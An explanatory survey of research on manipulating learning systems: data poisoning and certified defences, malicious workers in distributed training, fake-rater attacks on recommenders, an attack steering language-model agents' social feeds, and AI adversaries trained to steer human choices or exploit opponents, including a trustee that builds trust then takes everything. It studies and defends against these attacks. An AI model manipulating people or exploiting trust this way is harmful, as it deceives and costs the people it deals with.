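The guarantee assumes that an adversary can't give a headline a false date, though Wang and Feizi allow it to block an honest item and repost it later. It would be easier for a patient adversary to start earlier. The proof assumes that one bad headline may control the model for its month, so in the worst case one bad headline a month for 13 months could overturn a unanimous vote of 24 models.

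### Adversaries that watch the training

All the voting certificates compare two finished data sets, one clean and one poisoned, but a live system may not fit this comparison. The adversary sees the model after each update, including the effects of any randomness in training, and can choose its next example in response. Honest users may also react to the model. If poisoning changes a chatbot's answers, it changes the feedback on those answers too, so there is no single clean data set from which to count changes. Harm also builds up while the model is in use, whereas a certificate for a fixed data set covers only the final model.

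An adversary that watches training can invalidate proofs that assume it chose its data before training started. Watching doesn't by itself invalidate the proof for a vote among models, because that proof already holds however the poisoned models vote.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes certificates that bound the average harm per round, in the long run, from an adversary that reacts to what it has seen. The learner updates its estimate after each example, using only that example and its current estimate. Each example comes from the adversary with a fixed probability ε, and otherwise from a clean source that never changes. The adversary has seen everything so far and can send any example from an allowed set.

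To compute it, the researchers choose a function λ that gives a number to every possible estimate, roughly measuring how useful that estimate is to the adversary. They then find the largest possible value, over all estimates and all allowed examples, of

harm now + (expected λ after the next update) − (λ now)

If this is never more than c, the long-run average harm is at most c, because summing over the rounds cancels every λ term except the first and last. The bound also covers patient adversaries, since holding back to reach a better position raises λ, and that gain is already included in the calculation. Any λ gives a valid bound, so Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for the one that gives the lowest.

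Suppose a learner tracks an average by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new number. The clean numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 5 per cent of the numbers come from an adversary who can send anything from −10 to 10. If the harm is the squared error, the best quadratic λ is about 7.3 times the squared error, and the certificate is 0.71. An adversary that always sends 10 causes an average squared error of 0.55. One that watches the estimate can cause somewhat more by pushing it further from 0 on whichever side it is already on.

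The designer can use the certificate to choose the learner's settings. If the learner moves only a hundredth of the way each round, the certificate falls to 0.30, but the learner needs about 230 rounds instead of 22 to cover 90 per cent of a real shift. The certificate doesn't account for this slower response because it assumes that the clean source never changes. Smaller steps can't reduce the certificate below 0.25, since an adversary that always sends 10 moves the average of the whole stream by 0.5.

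Bose and colleagues choose settings that minimise the learner's ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certificate. The loss and the certificate both depend on the clean data, which the learner hasn't seen yet, so the researchers average over similar data sets. To tune a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, for example, they used other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9.

They tested the method on three kinds of task:

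- **Estimating averages.** The learner estimated 20 averages at once and added random noise to its updates. Bose and colleagues tuned the noise on ten simulated data sets and report significantly lower error on 50 new ones than without the defence.
- **Classifying images.** Linear classifiers used 30 features that an existing neural network had extracted from each image. With 1 to 5 per cent of the examples poisoned, three kinds of attack all did less harm than the certificates allowed.
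- **Scoring chatbot answers.** A model of similar size learned to rate answers for helpfulness and correctness, as companies do when they train chatbots on human feedback.

The parts that learned had only about 30 adjustable weights, and the researchers left deep learning to future work.

A patient adversary would violate the assumption that every example has the same chance of being poisoned. In the example with steps of a tenth, it could send nothing for 950 rounds and then send the number 10 for 50 rounds in a row. It still poisons only 5 per cent of the data, but the estimate rises to 9.9. If it repeats this every thousand rounds, the average squared error is about 4, more than five times the certified limit.

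### Small biases in distributed training

Sometimes many computers, called workers, train one model together. In each round, every worker uses its own data to calculate a gradient, the direction in which the model should change, and a server averages the gradients. If some workers may be malicious, the server can use something like a median instead, so that extreme gradients have little effect.

This limits the damage in any one round but not over many rounds. Suppose 5 of 25 workers are malicious, and they always report a value one standard deviation below the truth. Such a report does not look suspicious, because about one in six honest reports is at least that low. With plain averaging, the malicious workers shift the result by 0.2 standard deviations per round. Over 100 rounds, these shifts add up to 20 standard deviations, while the honest workers' random errors mostly cancel, leaving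 a total of about 1.8.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove a limit on any rule that combines workers' reports while ignoring which worker sent which report in earlier rounds. On some problems, such a rule leaves an error of at least order δσ²/μ however long training lasts, where δ is the share of malicious workers, σ² is the variance of honest reports and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The limit applies to medians and most other popular rules.

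Their remedy gives the system a memory.

1. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one.
2. The server starts from the combined result of the previous round and caps how far each worker's report can differ from it.
3. The server averages the capped reports and updates the model.

If workers average over 100 rounds, honest reports vary only a tenth as much, but a constant bias stays the same size. In the example, the malicious workers' reports are now ten standard deviations from the truth. These workers can send a false average, but the cap limits its effect.

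The guarantee covers cases where up to 10 per cent of workers are malicious. After T rounds with n workers, the average squared gradient, which is zero when the model has nothing left to correct, is of order

√((σ²/T) × (1/n + δ))

This shrinks towards zero as training continues, so the bias no longer leaves a permanent error. With ten malicious workers out of 100, training takes about 11 times as many rounds to reach a given level as it would with none, ignoring constants. Those constants are large, and one of them is 4,000.

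In tests, 25 workers trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20. Five of the workers were malicious, or 11 in one type of attack, which is more than the proof allows. The remedy still came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. It also avoided a weakness of medians, which can discard honest but unusual data. When half of the training images showed one digit and a quarter showed another, models trained with median-based rules learned only those two digits, even with no malicious workers.

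The proof assumes that the same workers are malicious throughout. If the adversary can control different workers in each round, the impossibility result applies to every method, including those with memory. An adversary could do this by changing identities, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack that uses the history too, getting around the cap with the previous combined result, which the server sends to all workers.

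### Filters without a general guarantee

A defence that takes less computation is to reject suspicious examples before the learner sees them. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) tested such filters on simple linear classifiers that update after every example. They proved the conditions under which certain filters block or allow an attack, but didn't derive a certificate for the whole learning process.

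The weakest filter rejects examples whose values are too large overall. An adversary can always get past it and move the classifier close to any target, and getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of extra examples. A second filter rejects examples too far from the average of their class, much like the detector with a moving centre. The best filter, called Slab, measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. It could block the attacks even when loose enough to accept 70 to 80 per cent of clean examples.

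With 10 per cent of the stream poisoned, results also depended on how hard the task was. On a breast cancer data set with nine features, clean examples quickly undid the damage. On film reviews with 100 features, attacks on weakly filtered learners caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with an extreme case that has 10,000 features, where each clean example teaches the learner about only one feature but a poisoned example can affect many. In this case, the adversary can almost certainly make the learner misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples.

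Stricter filtering doesn't always help, because it also removes legitimate data. Error rates were usually lowest when the filter accepted 70 or 90 per cent of examples.

Wang and colleagues never updated the filters, which they built from clean data that the adversary couldn't alter. If an operator updated a filter with data from the stream to keep up with real change, a patient adversary could try to shift it gradually, as with the retrained detectors.

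## How do fake raters win a recommender system's trust, and what limits the damage?

Fake raters gain influence over a recommender system by behaving like ordinary users until the system treats their ratings as a good guide to other people's tastes. They then use that influence to promote or bury an item. Filters that reject odd-looking data have trouble with them, because nearly everything a fake account submits may be an accurate rating. Several designs therefore limit how much harm any account can do, whoever runs it.

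### How fake accounts become neighbours

Most recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings, clicks or purchases of people with similar records. In the nearest-neighbour version, the system finds the users whose past ratings agree best with Alice's and averages their ratings of a film she hasn't seen. Other versions compare items and recommend films that appeal to the same people as the films Alice already likes.

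Suppose a site predicts Alice's ratings by averaging those of her ten closest neighbours, who give a certain film two stars out of five. Someone then opens ten accounts and rates popular films the way most people with Alice's tastes do, until these accounts match her ratings more closely than her real neighbours do. If all ten then give the film five stars, the site predicts that Alice will too. The earlier ratings were accurate and perhaps useful, and the adversary gained nothing from them at the time.

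Security researchers call manipulation by fake raters a shilling attack. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2018) describes how someone manipulated Amazon's system into recommending a gay sex manual to people who looked at a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide.

Earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts to make up more than 1 per cent of all users, which looked like a serious obstacle on a large site. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent by using a second item. The fake profiles promote an item that the target users are likely to want anyway, and also include the item the attacker wants to sell. The recommender learns to associate the two and begins to recommend both.

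In a test on Amazon book data, fake profiles equal to 0.1 per cent of users put the attacker's item in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14 per cent of real users. With 0.05 per cent, which would be 500 accounts on a site with a million users, the figure was 0.38 per cent. The closest comparable attack without a bridge reached no real users at either level. These tests used public data sets, however, and Mao and colleagues point out that a real attacker would also have to get past registration limits and bot detection.

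### Leading a feed step by step

Recommenders now also choose posts for AI agents that run social media accounts on people's behalf. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, tested whether an attacker could lead such an agent's feed away from its owner's interests in small steps. They used OASIS, a simulated social platform, with a recommender that scores each post as follows:

score = (similarity to the user's profile) × (1 + average similarity to the user's last five liked posts)

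The attacker added 200 posts to a pool of 2,000. These posts formed five stages, from close to the user's profile to well outside it. In each round, the recommender showed the agent ten random posts from the 100 with the highest scores. When the agent liked posts from one stage, the scores of similar posts in the next stage rose. The attacker published everything at the start, so it was an oblivious adversary. It was patient in that its early posts did little except match the user's interests.

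Xing and colleagues ran 400 rounds for each of 50 user profiles, with six language models as the agent. Depending on the model, last-stage posts first filled half of the feed between rounds 179 and 247 on average. Between 48 and 68 of the attacker's posts reached the top 100 despite being too far from the user's profile to qualify on similarity alone, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of these. Two of the models liked the attacker's posts about as often as ordinary ones, so the attack didn't depend on unusually appealing posts.

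The early stages helped less than one might expect. An attacker using only last-stage posts still reached 40 of the 50 users, and adding the earlier stages raised this to all 50.

The formula also limits how far the feed can drift. Past likes can at most double a post's score, and they also raise the scores of ordinary posts. If an ordinary post needs a similarity of 0.8 to reach the top 100, an attacker's post in theory still needs about 0.59. The experiment left out other users' activity and covered one type of recommender. It measured what the agents saw and liked, which may not affect what they do elsewhere.

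### Faking agreement between opponents

A site can make fake support harder by requiring agreement among people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, works this way. Users write notes that correct misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and the system fits all the ratings with a formula:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position)

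The positions usually reflect politics. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings and its quality score stays low. X displays a note only if its quality score is above about 0.40.

An account's position depends on its past ratings, so a patient group can give its accounts opposing histories and then have them agree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, simulated this on X's public data. After 100 simulated accounts had each rated 100 existing notes, their positions covered most of the usual range. For 7.0 per cent of the notes with below-median quality scores, fewer than ten ratings from such accounts would have been enough to lift the note over the threshold. The figure was 10.7 per cent when the accounts held more extreme positions, as some real users do. No note that the system already scored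 as unhelpful could be lifted over the threshold this way.

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone plans, because X requires a verified phone number for each account. Reusing the accounts on many notes would lower the cost per note but make the group easier to detect. The estimate covers only the core formula, not X's other safeguards.

X now also calculates a quality score for each note from only the ratings it asked users to give. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note. If the system asked a random 1 per cent of users about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts to have the same influence, which would raise the cost to about $3,000. Honest users can still rate whatever they like.

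### Clicks that spoil other people's feeds

Sometimes a small group can do damage without first earning any trust. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) designed a filter that provably keeps the average share of unwanted items in people's feeds below a chosen limit. The filter removes items that a user seems likely to reject, using a cutoff based on past clicks on a "Not Interested" button. It replaces them with items the user has already seen and not rejected.

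De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, examined what happens when a group uses the button strategically. Suppose the limit is α, the group makes up a share β of the users whose clicks set the cutoff, and its members reject a share r of their recommendations. The average share of unwanted items for everyone else is then at most about

α − βr

The guarantee therefore still holds, and other users see less unwanted content than it allows. But the group has used up part of that allowance, so the system filters everyone more strictly than they wanted.

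A small group of users can sharply raise the average rejection rate because honest users reject only about 0.002 per cent of items. If 1 per cent of users reject a tenth of the items they see, they add 0.1 percentage points to the average, fifty times the honest users' rate.

De Toni and colleagues tested this with data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. About 40 users, or 1 per cent of those who set the cutoff, reduced a standard measure of ranking quality for other users by up to 20 per cent while rejecting no more than 1 per cent of the items they saw. This worst case assumes the group knows the platform's hidden risk scores. Groups that relied on visible signs, such as likes, did little damage until they rejected about a tenth of what they saw. At that rate, the best-informed group could make repeats account for up to 80 per cent of other people's recommendations.

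However, the groups couldn't suppress a chosen topic. Rejecting videos in one category reduced that category's exposure no more than rejecting the same number of videos at random. De Toni and colleagues propose setting a separate cutoff for each user, which limited the damage in their tests because the groups no longer shared a cutoff with everyone else.

### Spending only what an account has earned

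Most defences against fake raters try to detect them and give their ratings less weight. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* that older detectors rely on rules of thumb or labelled examples of fraud, while some newer ones use a language model to assess how suspicious an account looks. Detection cannot guarantee protection against an account that has behaved well so far.

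The influence limiter, introduced in 2007, works without identifying which accounts are fake. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes how it protects the recommendations for a single user.

1. Give each rater a starting balance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept.
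2. When a rater rates an item, let the rating move the prediction for Alice, but never so far that it could add more error than the rater's balance.
3. If Alice later rates the item herself, calculate how much the move reduced or increased the error, and add that amount to the balance or subtract it.

Suppose a designer wants to withstand 100 fake accounts and accepts 1 unit of damage, where 1 unit is the error of the worst possible prediction for one item. Each account then starts with a balance of 0.01. A patient adversary first uses one account to give accurate ratings, which reduce the errors in the predictions Alice receives by a total of 0.60. The account's balance rises to 0.61. The account then praises bad films. Once these ratings have added 0.61 of error, the balance is zero and the account has no influence left. Alice has gained 0.60 and lost 0.61, for a net loss of 0.01. If all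 100 accounts do this, her net loss is 1 unit, however long they wait before turning against her.

Under the limiter, earning trust first doesn't help an adversary, because it can only undo improvements it has already made to the predictions. An account that praises a film everyone already likes hardly changes the prediction, so it earns almost no trust. Exponential weights, by contrast, rewards an adviser for being right even when everyone else was right too.

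The guarantee holds whatever the share of honest raters, but it covers only each rating's immediate effect on the prediction. A rating can also change how the recommender interprets later ratings. For example, a fake account might give ratings that make an honest user with very different tastes look similar to Alice. That user's next ratings would then distort the predictions for Alice, and the limiter would penalize the honest user for the error. Resnick and Sami consider this threat more serious in recommender systems than in prediction markets, because attackers can often work out in advance how a well-known algorithm will respond. They left it as an open problem.

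### What genuine raters lose

A genuine newcomer also starts with almost no influence. Suppose each of Bob's ratings would reduce Alice's error by 0.5 if it counted fully, but the limiter counts it in proportion to his balance until the balance reaches 1. Until then, his balance grows by half with each rating, and Alice misses most of his early help.

| Fake accounts the system can withstand | Bob's starting balance | Ratings before he has full influence | Improvement Alice loses |
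|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 12 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 23 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 35 | 16.0 |

Alice incurs a loss for every genuine rater like Bob. That loss grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts, so each hundredfold increase in fake accounts adds about the same amount to it.

Resnick and Sami prove that this loss is unavoidable, apart from a constant factor. In the worst case, any recommender that keeps the damage from n fake accounts below a fixed level must discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater. The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. Among 1,000 accounts that guess whether Alice will like each item, about one will get the first ten right, and among a million, about one will get the first 20 right. A recommender can't distinguish such an account from a well-informed newcomer with the same record, so it has to limit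 the influence of both, and it would have to ignore everyone to withstand an unlimited number of fakes.

### Rewarding only the help that Alice needed

On most sites, few people vote on any one item. If 0.1 per cent of a million users vote on a news story, 1,000 fake accounts are enough to match them. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) concludes that limiting the number of accounts won't protect a recommender. A trial period doesn't work either, because a fake account can vote for ten good stories and then start to cheat. The system ignores accounts that are still on trial, so those ten votes don't help the person receiving recommendations.

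DSybil is for sites where each item is either good or bad. It uses only votes in favour of an item, and a new account starts with no trust.

1. If the combined trust of an item's voters is above a threshold, recommend that item. If no item qualifies, recommend one at random.
2. If Alice finds the item bad, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If she finds it good and it was a random pick, divide a fixed amount of trust among those of its voters who have none, then double the trust of all its voters.
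4. If she finds it good and its voters already had enough trust, change nothing.

Because of step 4, fake accounts can't build up trust by voting for items that DSybil would have recommended anyway.

The guarantee assumes that some honest users, called guides, share Alice's tastes and rarely or never vote for items she would find bad. D is the smallest number of guides who together have voted for most of the good items. Whenever DSybil randomly picks a good item that one of these guides voted for, the guide's trust doubles. If M is the largest number of fake votes on any item, a guide needs only about log M doublings before its vote alone is enough for a recommendation. Random picks therefore stop after a while, and fake accounts then have no way to gain new trust. Whenever DSybil recommends a bad item because of its voters' trust, those voters together lose a fixed amount of trust. The expected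 number of bad recommendations is therefore of order D log M, and Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order.

Suppose half of all stories are good, five guides have voted for 60 per cent of the good ones, and up to 1,000 honest users vote on each story. With up to 1,000 fake votes per story, the bound is about 430 bad recommendations, no matter how long Alice uses the site. With ten billion fake votes per story, the bound rises to 1,200, which is as many stories as Alice would read in two months at 20 a day.

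The bound holds for every attack, including those by accounts that behave well for months before they cheat. DSybil does better if Alice has used it for a while before an attack begins. In simulations based on a year of data from the news site Digg, with up to ten billion fake votes per story, about 12 per cent of recommendations were bad. This fell to about 4 per cent when Alice had started using DSybil a month before the attack.

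### Averages and communities

Yan and Van Roy obtain a guarantee without keeping a reputation for any account. They study what they call linear filters, whose predictions are a weighted mixture of what the filter would predict from the honest data alone and what it would predict from the fake data alone. The filter doesn't know which data are fake. But each time Alice rates something, whichever part of the mixture predicted her rating better gains weight. If a share r of the data is fake and Alice has rated n products, then

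average distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Distortion here is a standard measure of how far the fake data shifts the predicted probabilities. Suppose 10 per cent of the data is fake and the filter would be right 80 per cent of the time without it. If Alice rates 21 products before she receives recommendations, the filter will still be right about 75 per cent of the time. By the same formula, she would need to rate about 139 products for the same accuracy if half of the data is fake, and about 920 if 99 per cent is.

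Nearest-neighbour methods have no such guarantee, because Alice's new ratings may remove honest users from her set of neighbours and leave fake ones. In a test on Netflix ratings with added fake profiles, a nearest-neighbour method produced distortion far above the bound. The distortion from a linear filter and from a closely related method stayed below it.

The bound applies only to the average over all the products Alice rates, so it gives poor protection against a seller who has only one product to promote. With 10 per cent fake data, it would allow the seller to concentrate all the distortion on that product and shift the predicted chance that Alice likes it by up to about 23 percentage points.

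Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers a whole community instead of a single user. In each round, two users meet and decide whether to deal with each other, for example by doing a favour. For every pair, the protocol keeps a probability that they will deal, which starts at 1, and an online learning algorithm adjusts it as results come in. The benchmark is what the honest users would have earned if they had dealt only with one another. With N users, T rounds and payoffs of at most ρ, their total falls short of this benchmark by at most an amount of order

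ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3)

This holds for every group that follows the protocol, even if its members don't know who else belongs to it. If each user has 1,000 rounds and payoffs are at most 1, each dishonest user reduces the honest users' total payoff by an amount of order 100. Christiano also proves that under any protocol, honest users must sometimes lose an amount of order 32 per dishonest user to find out who the dishonest users are.

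The protocol needs a way to confirm which account sent a message. Digital signatures can do this, but they don't stop one person from holding many accounts. The protocol also only approves or blocks meetings that someone else proposes, so it can't find Alice the best of a hundred sellers. And it doesn't ensure that following it is in each honest user's interest.

### Ratings that cost money

AI agents now buy online services from one another's owners without a person approving each purchase, and they need a way to choose a provider. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates providers using only records of past payments. Its data cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days on x402, the largest such marketplace. The median payment was one cent.

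To rate an unfamiliar provider for a buyer, Anduin finds other buyers who have paid both that provider and some of the providers this buyer already uses. It treats the payments as pipes of different widths and calculates how much could flow from the buyer, through the shared providers and the other buyers, to the new provider. An adversary can open any number of accounts and have them pay its own service, since the money comes back to it. But to affect the rating, each account must also pay honest providers that the buyer uses, and the adversary doesn't get that money back. If the adversary spends m dollars at those providers, its service's rating can't exceed m, however many accounts it has.

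Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. They then calculated the lowest cost for an adversary to put its own service at the top of all 813 lists.

| Rating rule | Buyers whose actual choice it ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paying customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
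| Anduin, most accurate version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin was about as accurate as collaborative filtering and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days before the test. Reaching first place for only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291.

The proof assumes that the adversary owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. A patient adversary can break this assumption by running an honest service until the buyer becomes a customer. Its fake accounts can then pay that service at a cost of no more than the transaction fees, and those payments help raise the rating of the next service the adversary wants to promote. Anduin's strictest version still limits the damage, because no rating can exceed the buyer's total spending. But that version ranked the buyer's actual choice first only about 5 per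 cent of the time, and the more accurate versions have no such limit.

### Free identities and varying stakes

When new accounts are free, an adversary can create more of them than the designer planned for. An influence limiter set up for 100 fake accounts allows up to 100 units of damage if 10,000 appear, because each account starts with its own balance. The designer can plan for more fakes, but genuine raters then lose more influence, by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number planned for. The bound on DSybil's bad recommendations also grows with the logarithm of the number of fakes, as does the number of ratings a linear filter needs.

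The loss that Christiano's protocol allows grows in inverse proportion to the share of users who are honest. Suppose each favour between honest users is worth about 1 and there are 1,000 rounds per user. Ignoring constant factors, if half of all users are honest, each of them could gain 500 and might lose 200 of that under the protocol. If a tenth are honest, each could gain 100, but the loss could be 1,000. With so few honest users, the guarantee would become useful only after about a million rounds per user.

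In practice, designers make each account require resources to use. If an item gets an unusually large number of votes, DSybil can require each voter to solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week. An adversary would then need about a million computers to cast ten billion votes.

Varying stakes are a separate problem. The influence limiter, DSybil and the linear filters count every error equally, as the learner with two advisers did. An account could improve predictions for $5 books by 5 units, then worsen those for $500 laptops by the same amount, and the limiter would record no net damage. Christiano's bound accounts for money, but it grows with the largest payoff. If most deals are worth $5 and a few are worth $500, the possible cost per dishonest user over 1,000 rounds is on the order of $50,000, far more than most users' deals are worth in total.

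The limiter's designer could keep the balances in dollars, but genuine raters would then need much longer to become useful for expensive purchases. A rater who saves Alice $2.50 with each book rating would need about 200 such ratings before their opinion of a $500 laptop counted fully.

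## Can a machine learn to steer people and other learning agents?

Researchers devised most of the strategies so far by working out how to exploit a learning rule they already knew. Nobody knows the exact rule a person learns by, but a machine can fit an approximate one to records of people's choices and then practise against it. In small tasks, this has been enough to steer both people and other learning programs.

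### Practising on a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such an adversary in three steps.

1. Fit a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next, to records of people doing a task normally. The network learns to predict a person's next action from their past actions and rewards.
2. Freeze this network and train a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary decides which rewards or signals come next, and it earns points when the network does what the adversary wants.
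3. Let the adversary face real people. The network follows each person's actions, and the adversary uses the network's internal state to choose the next reward.

Training directly on people would have taken far too many rounds.

The first task was a bandit problem from a competition to find the best way of influencing choices, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A person chooses between two squares 100 times and sees after each choice whether it earned a one-cent reward. The adversary decides before each choice whether each square will pay. It has to give each square exactly 25 rewards over the whole task, so it can't simply make its target square the better option.

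Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. The second group chose the target 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 76 per cent for the network. The gap may come from differences between the two groups, or from the adversary pushing the network into situations that rarely arise in normal play, where its predictions are less reliable.

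The adversary worked mainly by hiding rewards. It began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once a person had settled on the target, the adversary placed the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so most of them went unseen. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later. If the person started choosing the other square, it rewarded the target more often for a while.

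The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. This adversary reached 73 per cent with a different schedule. It gave the target square a few rewards in the first half and gave the other square none until near the end. Each adversary did badly against the learner that the other had trained on, with scores of 55 and 58 per cent. An adversary of this kind therefore needs data on the type of learner it will face.

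The trained adversary did not clearly outperform a rule written by hand. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the rule that won the competition, which tested its entries on 3,521 people. The rule rewarded the target option in a regular pattern with slowly growing gaps, and broke off the pattern whenever a person tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly the trained adversary's figure, although the two methods were tested on different people.

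Under this rule, people who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, and the rest earned 24.6. Each option held 25 rewards, so always choosing the same one would have earned 25. By the usual measure, the second group's regret was only 0.4 rewards, even though the rule had misled many of them about which option was better.

The adversary was more constrained in the second task, which tests self-control. People press a key when they see a common "go" signal and hold back when they see a rare "no-go" signal. The adversary could only choose the order of 350 signals, without seeing how anyone responded. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the no-go signals towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them far enough apart that people didn't become alert.

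### Earning trust and spending it

In the third task, the adversary learned to give something up early. In each of the task's ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as it likes. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee, whose goal was to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds.

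Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment. The adversary, trained against a network fitted to this data, learned to make high repayments at first, cut them sharply later and return nothing in the last round. If a person invested only about a fifth of their money early on, the adversary returned up to 75 per cent of the tripled investment.

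Suppose the person sends 4 units. The trustee receives 12, returns 9 and keeps 3. If this persuades the person to send all 20 units in a later round, the trustee receives 60 and can keep everything. Against 209 people, the adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee had. It was trained only to maximise its earnings, and nobody programmed it to build trust and then exploit it.

The researchers trained another trustee to make both players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it narrowed the gap. Early on, it also repaid very small investments generously, because it couldn't equalise the earnings unless people invested more. An investor who starts cautiously may therefore not be able to tell from the first few rounds which of the two trustees they face.

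### Detecting a steered chooser

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed the bandit and go/no-go tasks with much smaller networks of only four internal units. For each kind of event, they calculated where a network's preference would settle if that event kept repeating. When the repeated event was choosing the first square and getting nothing, the preference settled at −0.24 without an adversary and at +1.11 with one. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual for such models, the chance of choosing a given square rises from 44 to 75 per cent.

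The settling points for rewarded choices hardly moved. The adversary seems mainly to have changed how people respond when they get no reward, which fits with it rewarding the target only occasionally.

About 36 per cent of people resisted the adversary, and these people had almost no preference to begin with. They may be hard to steer because the adversary can't predict their next choice, and so can't hide rewards from them.

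George and colleagues propose an audit based on these settling points. The auditor fits a small network to the log of each user's behaviour, calculates the settling point for unrewarded choices, and flags the user if it lies outside the range found in unsteered people. They expect this to reveal steering before the person's behaviour visibly changes. But the auditor needs reliable data on unsteered people, and a real improvement in one of the options might also shift the settling point. The method would also need considerable changes to work on a news feed, where the options change every day.

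### Rewarding an agent for what its opponent learns

Opponent shaping similarly trains a program to influence other learning programs. An ordinary learner treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment, but a shaper's reward is counted over the opponent's whole learning process. The shaper can therefore gain by changing what the opponent learns, even if doing so lowers its own reward at first.

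Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with an algorithm called LOLA, which accounts for how its moves will affect the opponent's next update. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learning agents end up defecting. LOLA agents instead arrived at tit for tat, which surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). However, LOLA has to know the opponent's learning rule and looks only one update ahead.

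M-FOS, a successor from 2022, avoids both problems by playing many games against an opponent that updates after each one, and learning from the total result. It rediscovered extortion, a strategy theorists had first described ten years earlier, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate but takes most of the gains.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended the method to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters, and answered with a single token in each round. The ordinary learner updated after every game of 20 rounds to increase its own reward. The shaper updated only after five games, using its total reward from all of them. It also saw a running count of the outcomes, while the ordinary learner saw only the last round.

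They tested the shaper in five games with two actions each:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A player who defects alone gets 4, and the other gets 0.
- **Matching pennies.** The shaper wins 1 from its opponent if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't.
- **Chicken.** Both get 2 if they swerve and lose 5 if they drive straight on. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3.
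- **Stag hunt.** Both get 4 if they hunt a stag together and 1 if they both hunt hares. A player who hunts a stag alone gets 0, and the other gets 3.
- **Modified prisoner's dilemma.** The shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3. Everything else stays the same.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
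|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

During training in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply from a high starting level. It then held its cooperation steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until the shaper was defecting almost all the time. Opponents that started out less cooperative needed a longer period of cooperation before the shaper could exploit them. In chicken, early in training, the shaper stopped swerving and left the opponent to adapt.

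The extra information does not explain the shaper's success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current game, it gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it seemed to gain, earning 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38. But changing the words for the opponent's two actions changed how the opponent played at the start, and the better-informed learner then earned 1 to its opponent's 3. The shaper won against both versions of the opponent.

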